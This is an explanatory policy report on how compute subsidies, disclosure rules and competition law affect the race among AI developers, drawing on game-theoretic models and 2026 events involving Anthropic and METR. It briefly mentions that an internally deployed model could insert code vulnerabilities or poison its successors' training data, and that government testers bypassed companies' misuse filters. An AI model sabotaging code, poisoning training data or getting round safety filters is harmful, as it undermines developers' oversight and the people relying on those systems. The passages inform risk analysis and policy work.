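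In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, and warned that hype could make a race more dangerous than it needed to be. Developers now expect it much sooner and can predict the returns to compute fairly well, so by the same reasoning the race has probably become more decisive. But even with predictable progress, a lead of a few months may not settle who wins if rivals can copy a breakthrough quickly.

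Historical cases offer suggestive evidence about the effects of information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States raced to catch up. In 1961 the United States discovered that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible information would have shown that the United States was not behind.

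Sputnik showed everyone that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite, and the United States responded by reviving its own delayed programme and launching a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, assembled six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are weak evidence for it. South Africa may have avoided a race because few of its enemies could have joined one. The missile case is still a useful warning for a subsidy programme, because it shows what can happen when one side exaggerates and the other cannot check.

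### Dangerous demands

Uncertainty can also stop rivals from reaching a bargain that would have prevented the race. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that, because war destroys value, some peaceful settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting. They may fight anyway if each knows its own strength better than the other does and has a reason to misstate it. A side that doesn't know how much its opponent would concede may demand too much.

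An invented example shows how this could apply to AI. A leader and a laggard can divide a prize worth 1, or they can race, which destroys 0.2 of it and leaves 0.8. The laggard knows whether it is strong or weak, but the leader does not. The laggard's outside option is what it expects from a race, which is 0.5 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. The leader makes one offer, and they race if the laggard refuses.

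If the leader offers 0.5, weak and strong laggards both accept, and the leader keeps 0.5. If it offers 0.2, a weak laggard accepts and the leader keeps 0.8, but a strong laggard refuses and the leader gets 0.3 from the race. This risk of refusal makes the low offer a dangerous demand. If the laggard is strong with probability p, the low offer gives the leader 0.8 − 0.5p on average, which is more than 0.5 when p is below 0.6.

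More generally, the leader gambles when p is below:

(gap between the outside options) ÷ (gap between the outside options + what a race destroys)

Government help changes this threshold by changing the outside options.

| Help for the laggard | Strong type expects | Weak type expects | Leader gambles if chance of a strong laggard is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Access that helps only the weak type | 0.5 | 0.4 | 33% |
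| Help that benefits only the strong type | 0.6 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Equal help for both types | 0.6 | 0.3 | 60% |

Suppose the leader thinks there is an even chance that the laggard is strong. If the government gives the laggard no help, the leader makes the low offer, and there is a 50 percent chance of a race. If the government gives weak laggards access to an advanced model, the low offer has to rise to 0.4. The leader then has little to gain by gambling on the low offer, so it offers 0.5 and there is no race.

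Helping the strong type has the opposite effect. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 65 percent chance that the laggard is strong. Without a programme, the leader makes a safe offer. With the help, a safe offer would have to be 0.6, so the leader gambles on offering 0.2, which a strong laggard rejects, and the chance of a race rises from zero to 65 percent. Chips might have this effect if only a developer with good researchers can use them. Access to a finished model might help a weak developer more, because a strong one already has something similar.

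The access works only if the laggard would keep it after bargaining failed. If the government would cut off a developer that started racing, the access adds nothing to the laggard's outside option, and the leader can go back to offering 0.2. But a government may not want to promise continued help to a developer that rejects an agreement.

The example also assumes that the parties can divide the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this poorly describes races for powerful technologies, because the winner may gain so much, so suddenly, that sharing makes little sense. Two companies could divide future profits through shares or licences, which a court could enforce. States would find that harder, and the safe offer isn't available if no one can credibly offer half the prize.

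### Why parties hide their strength

If the leader could verify the laggard's type, it would offer 0.5 to a strong laggard and 0.2 to a weak one, and they would never race. But the laggard has little reason to help the leader verify its type. A strong laggard gets 0.5 whether or not it proves its strength. A weak one might otherwise receive 0.5 from a cautious leader, in which case it would lose 0.3 by revealing its weakness.

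A laggard gains nothing by claiming to be strong, since a weak one would make the same claim. The political scientists Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori studied what happens when states can arm in private before they bargain. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the argument, states prefer to keep their capabilities private because they get better terms that way, even when secrecy makes war more likely. Part of the reason, as the example shows, is that a leader that knows exactly how strong its rival is will offer just enough to avoid a race and keep the rest.

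A government could therefore pay for disclosure, but this would not always improve safety. When the chance of a strong laggard is 50 percent, verification raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.55 to 0.65 without making the laggard worse off, because it prevents a race that would otherwise happen half the time. When the chance is 70 percent, the leader would make the safe offer even without verification. Verification then only moves money from weak laggards to the leader, and a public programme would be paying to help one company negotiate with another.

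### What applications and awards reveal

Developers applying for compute tell officials what they have, what they lack and what they hope to build. How truthfully they answer depends partly on how recipients are chosen. Applicants gain by understating their resources if aid goes to those in need, and by overstating their abilities if it goes to the most promising. Sovereign AI considers both technical quality and the need for compute, so applicants can gain by doing both. The two distortions do not cancel out, because one concerns resources and the other abilities.

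Officials can check a claim about chips more easily than a claim about talent. They can ask for invoices, cloud contracts or logs, but they would have to judge unpublished research to know whether a team was close to a breakthrough. A merit-based programme is therefore more exposed to exaggeration. A startup that boasts in public to win a grant could also convince rivals that they are further behind than they are, as Khrushchev's boast did.

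Rivals may also see the applications. In Britain's 2026 open call, applicants reviewed one another's proposals. This is an easy way to find expert reviewers for academic projects, but if frontier developers applied, they would see their competitors' plans.

Even if applications stay secret, the list of winners reveals information about developers' capabilities. Suppose a merit-based programme gives awards to 80 percent of strong laggards and 30 percent of weak ones, and the award is too small to change anyone's outside option. The table shows the chance of a race in the bargaining example without help, before and after the government starts publishing its awards.

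| Leader's initial belief that the laggard is strong | Chance of a race if awards are secret | Chance of a race if awards are public |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 0% | 14% |

In the first row, an award convinces the leader that the laggard is probably strong, so the leader stops risking the low offer. It still makes that offer to laggards without an award, and a tenth of all laggards are strong ones that the programme missed. The second row shows that a partly reliable signal can be worse than none. Without publication, the leader would have been cautious with everyone. Publication makes it confident that a laggard without an award is weak, and it is wrong often enough to start a race 14 percent of the time.

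If the developers are already racing and cannot bargain, the leader may learn from an award that the recipient has almost caught up. In a decisive race, both would then have a reason to cut corners. An announcement that could prevent a dangerous demand could therefore also provoke a dangerous race.

The size of a compute award is a weaker guide to the recipient's capability than it seems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the evaluator METR studied Anthropic and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's recent acceleration. Most of the speed-up came from AI itself, so a rival that counted Anthropic's chips would have missed it. Two startups with a million GPU hours each could likewise differ greatly in how well they use them.

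A government could reveal less by making all awards the same size or by publishing them after a delay. But equal awards would match recipients' needs poorly, and keeping the list of recipients secret would make favouritism harder to detect, which matters if the programme already favours some developers over others.

### How quickly rivals learn of restraint

A developer that has agreed to slow down needs to know what its rival is doing now, which is separate from how capable the rival is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each develop AI at full speed until they choose to stop for good. A disaster can happen only while at least one is still developing, and it ends both companies' profits. Once the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does.

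If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the one that stops first knows that its rival will follow, so neither goes past the point where the danger outweighs the gain. Delay weakens the reason to stop first, because a company that stops loses ground to its rival, and still faces the danger, until the rival notices. When the average delay is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although the companies might still stop together.

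In a version where the danger is constant, the longest average delay that rules out endless racing is:

(λ − α + β) ÷ (r × α)

Here λ is the rate of disaster, α is how fast a company's profits grow with its own progress, β is how fast they shrink with its rival's, and r is how heavily it discounts the future. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1. If these are yearly rates, a race has about a 63 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and the longest delay is 15 years, so almost any monitoring would be good enough.

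That comfortable result depends on trust. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each company thinks the other might be a fanatic that never stops. Take the same yearly rates, and suppose each company sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. The effect of faster news is then not what one would expect:

- With an average delay of more than about 28 months, the companies can still agree to stop on the same day, though they may also race forever.
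- Between about 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Below about 7 months, a company again has a reason to stop first.

When news travels slowly, a company that secretly keeps racing past the agreed day faces the danger for a long time before it learns whether its rival stopped. Faster news shortens that exposure, so each company prefers to wait for the other to stop first, and neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news travels faster still, because a willing rival will then soon stop too.

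These numbers come from one set of assumed values, so they should not be used to set a reporting deadline. Real companies can also resume work after a pause. The model still suggests that a little more transparency does not always help, and that prompt news of a pause can be more useful than a detailed account of capability. A subsidy programme could require recipients to let an inspector confirm within days whether they had stopped a training run, so that rivals would learn about the pause but not how to build the model.

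Hidden capability creates a similar problem for companies that pace themselves. In the model of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a company's new capabilities become visible only after a lag, and they earn no profits and create no danger until then. This assumption understates the danger of secret models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which a model could do harm while only its developer uses it. It could insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the training data of its successors, and someone could steal it. Longer secrecy may therefore raise the risk directly, as well as making restraint harder to sustain.

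### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best recent example of partial disclosure comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff from mid-August to late October 2026. METR called its access unprecedented, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for such work, though developers give it free use of their models.

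The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. That finding was public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

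Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports McCandlish's explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider cannot tell how much each mattered, because a company that cared only about profit would have made much the same redactions.

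Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR had secured the right in advance to say that information had been removed and whether important findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which might not be clear from a company's own report.

Anthropic's redactions separate two kinds of information that the formal models combine. Rivals learned how fast Anthropic was moving, but not what methods it used. Knowing the methods can speed up a rival directly, while knowing the pace can do so only by changing what the rival thinks it must do to keep up. The models of racing suggest that this indirect effect could be just as dangerous if the developers are close. The redactions did not reduce that risk, and avoiding it would have meant hiding the main finding from the public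 too.

Anthropic's reporting shows how a threshold can affect disclosure. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two times and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

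METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. A developer that faces new obligations above a threshold has a reason to report a number just below it. Anthropic may simply have condensed a difficult judgement into one sentence. Either way, outsiders learned about the difference only because METR had seen both versions.

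### Telling the government without telling rivals

Confidential disclosure partly avoids this problem, because officials learn how capable a developer is while its rivals remain uncertain. In May 2026, AI developers agreed to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, early access to new ones. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI had already let American and British government testers examine non-public versions of their misuse filters, and that the testers found ways to bypass them, which the companies could then fix.

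Early access of this kind fits the models of racing fairly well, because it can improve safety without showing two close rivals that they are close. It fits the bargaining model less well, because a leader that does not know how strong a laggard is may still make a dangerous demand, even if a government official knows. The government could prevent that only by sharing some information, perhaps by telling the leader that its offer is too low without saying why. It would then be taking part in the negotiation, and the laggard might regret having let the government test its model.

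Charnock and colleagues propose a similar division for models that developers use internally. They want developers to disclose how capable these models are, what they do, which safeguards apply and who controls them. They recognise that if a developer publicly revealed that it had moved a large share of its compute to internal use, competitors might feel forced to speed up their own automated research. They therefore propose that developers publish summaries and give the details to regulators or to outside experts who have signed confidentiality agreements.

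Safety practices are better suited to full publication than capabilities are. In the formal models, each developer correctly predicts how careful its rival will be, but a real developer may believe its rival is taking fewer precautions than it really is, and reduce its own in response. Evidence of the rival's precautions could correct that mistake. The exception is anything that would help an attacker, such as the exact design of a monitoring system.

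### Disclosure by condition and by law

A government can make disclosure a condition of aid, but California and New York have chosen to require it by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

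SB 53 also covers models that the public cannot use. Developers have to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries, though Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what they should disclose about internal models. A developer could comply by briefly stating that it had found the risk acceptable. Rivals can learn little about who is ahead from the frameworks or the incident reports, so these laws are unlikely to intensify a race and equally unlikely to stop a leader from misjudging a rival that is behind.

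The main advantage of a law is that it binds every developer it covers at the same time. No developer has to reveal its position while its rivals stay silent, and the developer with the most to hide cannot avoid the rule by turning down a grant. A condition attached to aid binds only developers that want the aid. Anthropic spends more on compute in a morning than the largest Sovereign AI award is worth, so it would have no reason to disclose its records to get an award.

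A developer's refusal of aid can be informative, but it is hard to interpret. The developer might be strong enough not to need help, might fear that an inspection would reveal its weakness, or might want to avoid the paperwork.

Conditions on public compute suit smaller developers better. A startup that depends on the compute would probably accept close inspection, and New York's revenue threshold leaves such companies out. Officials can also set conditions too detailed for a statute, such as monthly compute logs or the right to test a model before the next instalment of compute. Withholding that instalment could hurt a startup badly. By comparison, New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic spent on compute every half hour in the first half of 2026.

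Regulators can also keep test results confidential more easily than subsidy programmes can. A regulator can file a confidential report without acting on it, but a subsidy programme has to act on what it learns. If it gives more compute to developers with better confidential test results, anyone who can see the awards can roughly infer those results.

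## How rivals respond and what happens to competition

A government that helps one developer also changes what the others must do to keep up. Most of the models described so far assume that rivals calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead reports how people behaved in a simple race, although none of the players received a subsidy.

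### An experimental race

The participants played online in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and players did not know when it would end.

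The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, and companies that tied split them. A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

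The payoffs may help explain the first result. In a nine-round race between two companies that always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, it wins outright and can expect about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60 percent and about 99 when it is 90 percent. The incentive to choose Unsafe at least once is therefore nearly the same in both groups.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. When the two companies were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of the participant choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as they were if the rival had chosen Safe. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

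The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both companies had chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was only just statistically significant, and not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

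These patterns also do not establish cause and effect, because both players' earlier choices affect everything that follows. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. A setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk. Real companies also have boards, regulators and reputations, and decide over months instead of minutes.

The experiment makes it plausible that visible corner-cutting by one developer encourages it in another. If so, a subsidy that made its recipient more careful could make a rival more careful too, as long as the rival could see the difference. A more direct test would give one randomly chosen player a head start and observe the other. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing related measures, including monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns.

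### Helping a laggard catch up

If falling behind does make a developer reckless, a government might reduce the danger by helping it catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model when this works in a race between two states. In each period, a state can wait and learn more about a technology or deploy it in the hope of winning. A state that knows more can deploy an older version that it understands well or a more powerful but riskier one. A state that is behind has only the older version, which it does not yet understand well.

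The result depends on enmity, which again measures how bad losing to the rival is compared with a disaster. The table shows the model's results for the parameter values in one of the paper's illustrations. The assumed chance of disaster is 11 percent when a state deploys a version at the limit of its knowledge and 1 percent when it deploys an older, well-understood one. Each attempt with the older version has an assumed 14 percent chance of ending the race, through victory or disaster.

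| Enmity | Chance of disaster if the laggard is behind | Chance of disaster if it has caught up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 3% | 7% |
| 0.50 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 41% | 7% |

When enmity between the two states is lowest, both wait until the technology is safe before deploying it. At an enmity of 0.15, a state that is ahead waits, but neither waits if they are level, so helping the laggard catch up doubles the risk. At 0.50, the leader deploys the older version whether or not the laggard catches up, and the laggard waits while it is behind.

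At 0.95, a laggard deploys a technology it barely understands while it is still behind. Each attempt is more likely to cause a disaster (11 percent) than to win (3 percent), but the laggard takes the chance because losing is almost as bad as a disaster. After it catches up, it can deploy the same version with only a 1 percent risk of disaster.

A laggard whose technology hardly works has no realistic chance of winning, so it waits however much it fears losing. Help that makes it capable can therefore increase the danger, while further help that brings it level with the leader can reduce it. A subsidy programme that ran out of money halfway could leave the race at its most dangerous point.

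A developer that considers its rivals irresponsible may think their victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster, so enmity between companies is not necessarily lower than between hostile states. Some Anthropic staff describe their rivals as irresponsible. A developer can therefore care a great deal about safety and still take large risks when it is behind.

Stafford and colleagues caution against using their results as a general rule for whom to help, and think that reducing enmity may be more effective. They also find that small improvements in safety can backfire. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions if the risk from deployment is below about 17 percent. If it is above about 20 percent, neither state deploys them before the technology is fully safe. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make the race more dangerous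 overall, because the states would start deploying versions they had previously avoided.

### How many developers, and how much each one has

Public help can also change the number of developers in a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

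Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on AGI risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, a firm can expect to gain from building AGI despite the danger. Above it, building AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well try to win.

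Extra resources can reduce risk when there are fewer firms than this critical number, because firms can do more safety work alongside their capability work, but they increase risk when there are more. A general compute subsidy could therefore help in an industry with few developers and do harm in a crowded one, so a government would need to know which kind of industry it was subsidising. In Jensen and colleagues' model, it would instead need to know how steeply safety and performance trade off.

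Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This would be more radical than a subsidy, because a government would have to stop some companies from competing.

They also find that a cautious public project can help. It could reach AGI safely itself and encourage private developers to take more care. The government would control how the project used its compute, so it would not have to identify a company that would stay careful. But at the rate Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, a project of similar size would need about $18 billion a year for compute and infrastructure. A project that also had to produce quick results for its political sponsors might not stay cautious.

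### A common rule and one developer's restraint

In Gan's model, three racing developers take 18 months to build a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a rule that served their joint interests set the same share of compute for capability research at all three, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent.

Gan assumed the 18 months, as well as the 75 percent, and chose the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce the assumed race. The rule that produces the 69 months is also extreme, since it lets developers use only 0.06 percent of their compute for capability research. If the rule could delay the end of the race by at most 12 months, the best share for capability research would be 7.7 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

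Developers race for two reasons in this model. First, a developer that arrives earlier is more likely to lead the market, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Second, each developer counts only a third of the danger its research adds, because the other two developers bear the rest of the loss.

The race would slow greatly if speed no longer affected who won the market, or if developers counted all the danger they added. In the first case, developers would use 0.33 percent of their compute for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12 percent. In the second, they would still compete for the market, but they would use 3.1 percent of their compute for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 33 percent. A subsidy that rewarded whichever developer was ahead would work against safety here, because it would make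 speed more profitable.

A common rule helps less if the race is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the rule reduces it to about 4 percent. If the probability at full speed is set below about 12 percent, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race.

A government might instead pay one developer to slow down. If one of the three limits capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute, its rivals reduce their share only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a rule for all three would achieve.

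Whether rivals slow down depends on how valuable the market lead is. When one of three developers slows slightly, the other two slow only if the lead is worth more than three times what each developer would be worth without it. If it is worth less, they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about commitments. In their model, when a developer credibly promises to slow down, its competitors slow down too, and the promise can leave everyone better off. In both analyses, a promise is not enough if rivals doubt that the developer will keep it.

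Gan's results also depend on the number of developers:

| Developers | Compute for capability research | Length of race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Here a new developer brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among more firms. The table assumes that a new developer adds to the industry's total danger only if the race speeds up. If each developer adds its own danger, the existing ones may slow down when another joins, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

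The race also slows to the pace of the common rule if every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, and each bears the full danger of its own research because its discoveries move everyone forward. EuroHPC's requirement that companies publish the results of work on its machines is a limited version of this policy. A delay in publishing would restore some of the advantage of speed, and a developer could do its most valuable research on private machines. Foreign rivals could also read the findings, a possibility that Gan's model leaves out.

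### The White House Accord and Anthropic's delay

The main American agreement among leading developers does not limit how fast they develop AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. Each company would also have an internal team to check these controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

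The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord's terms as encouraging the companies to press ahead.

Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each developer would gain as much from speed as before. The accord could still reduce risk if audits led to more or better safety work, though faster racing would cancel part of the benefit. If every developer used 25 percent of its compute for safety, a common rule on capability research would cut the probability of catastrophe from 54 percent to 4 percent.

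A government could use the accord's audits to check whether developers qualified for a conditional subsidy. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method. Developers could choose auditors with different standards, so passing would not mean the same thing at each company.

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is a real but small example of one developer's restraint. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the company's approach but says it does not go far enough. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and its rivals have not agreed to match it.

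A wait on every new model could have a larger effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to study Amodei's proposal that developers wait before using new models for AI research. They estimate that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

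These delays are much milder than the restraint in Gan's example, where one developer almost stops its capability research for the whole race. They are also far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. A government that paid for a six-week delay could gain only a few extra days unless the payment also led other developers to slow down.

Many people at the leading companies doubt that one company can slow down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a letter in which 1,224 employees describe intense competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow down. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, so that a slowdown is possible later, but it does not ask for an immediate one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

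If American companies slowed down, foreign developers might slow down too, because they would have less American progress to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American progress. It concludes that limits on American compute or research methods would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require international coordination.

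### More entrants or fewer

Most existing compute programmes try to help new companies grow, but the racing models suggest that another frontier developer would increase the danger. This conflict is limited because many startups are not trying to build the most advanced general models. Free compute for a company that develops medicines or tests AI systems can increase competition in its own market without adding a developer to the frontier race. A subsidy large enough to create another OpenAI would be much harder to justify on safety grounds.

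Competition also has benefits that these models omit. Gan's model has no prices or customers, so it cannot measure the harm that a monopoly would do to buyers of AI services. Customers can also reward safety, although *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies still neglect research on catastrophic risks, whose benefits are more distant.

Even in deployment, competition does not always make companies move too fast. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that it can produce a race to the bottom when the first company to deploy gains an advantage, especially if the companies' technologies are similar. But a company may also wait to learn from a rival's experience, and too few companies may then enter the market. A subsidy for entry could help when companies are waiting, but could do harm when they are racing to deploy first.

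Reducing the number of frontier developers would also carry risks. The survivors could charge more and would have more political influence. If only one remained and its leaders became less careful, customers and officials would have no safer developer to turn to. A government that had helped create this monopoly might also be reluctant to admit the company had become unsafe.

The government would have power over companies that rely on public compute. A startup that received most of its compute from the state could find it hard to publish an unwelcome safety finding or refuse an official request. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a company and its government disagree about safety terms.

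### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

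The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Armed forces that rely on a model have reason to worry if a private company could change its behaviour or restrict its use during an operation. One can also argue that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use the tools they buy.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But in August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. As of mid-November, the appeals court's ruling stood.

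The government's concern could justify buying from another supplier. Labelling Anthropic a risk went further and penalised the company for terms that a programme favouring safety-conscious developers might have rewarded. Other parts of the government continued to work with Anthropic on the Genesis Mission.

Officials who can reward a developer for its safety policies can also punish one whose policies they dislike. A developer that depended on public compute would have more to lose in such a dispute than Anthropic, which has its own customers and can afford a long court case. The dependent developer might give up its restrictions before a judge had considered them.

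A government could limit its power over developers by publishing a fixed safety standard and letting an independent body decide who meets it. It could also promise not to withdraw compute over an unrelated disagreement, and give developers a quick way to appeal. These protections would make favouritism harder, though officials would still choose the standard and could write it to suit a particular company.

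### Competition law and limits on subsidies

Antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree among themselves to slow down. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

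Gan points out that American competition authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standards work by weighing their benefits against their harms. An agreement on how to test models would probably be easier to defend under this approach than one to delay their release, which rivals' customers could call a limit on supply. The White House Accord deals with safety controls, but its signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

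A conditional subsidy could avoid part of this problem, because rivals do not need to agree with one another about speed if each separately accepts the government's terms. The protection would be weaker if the developers negotiated the terms together first, or if a company's acceptance depended on a private promise from its competitors. A policy of consolidation would face a different obstacle, because competition authorities can challenge mergers that leave too few companies in a market.

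Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union generally prohibits state aid that favours particular companies and distorts competition between member states. Free computing time, like a grant, can count as aid. The European Commission may approve aid for purposes such as research, but a subsidy open to every developer that passed a safety audit would probably be easier to defend than one for a chosen company.

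Britain's Subsidy Control Act 2022 comes close to requiring additionality. Public bodies must consider whether a subsidy would change the recipient's behaviour, and a subsidy should not normally cover costs the recipient would have paid anyway. Public bodies must also weigh a subsidy's benefits against its harm to competition. A grant that let a developer move its existing safety compute to capability research would fit these principles poorly.

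The United States has no equivalent general law against subsidising a chosen company. Congress can set conditions when it provides the money, and courts can intervene if officials break those conditions or violate a company's constitutional rights. An American programme would therefore need its own rules on additionality and equal treatment.
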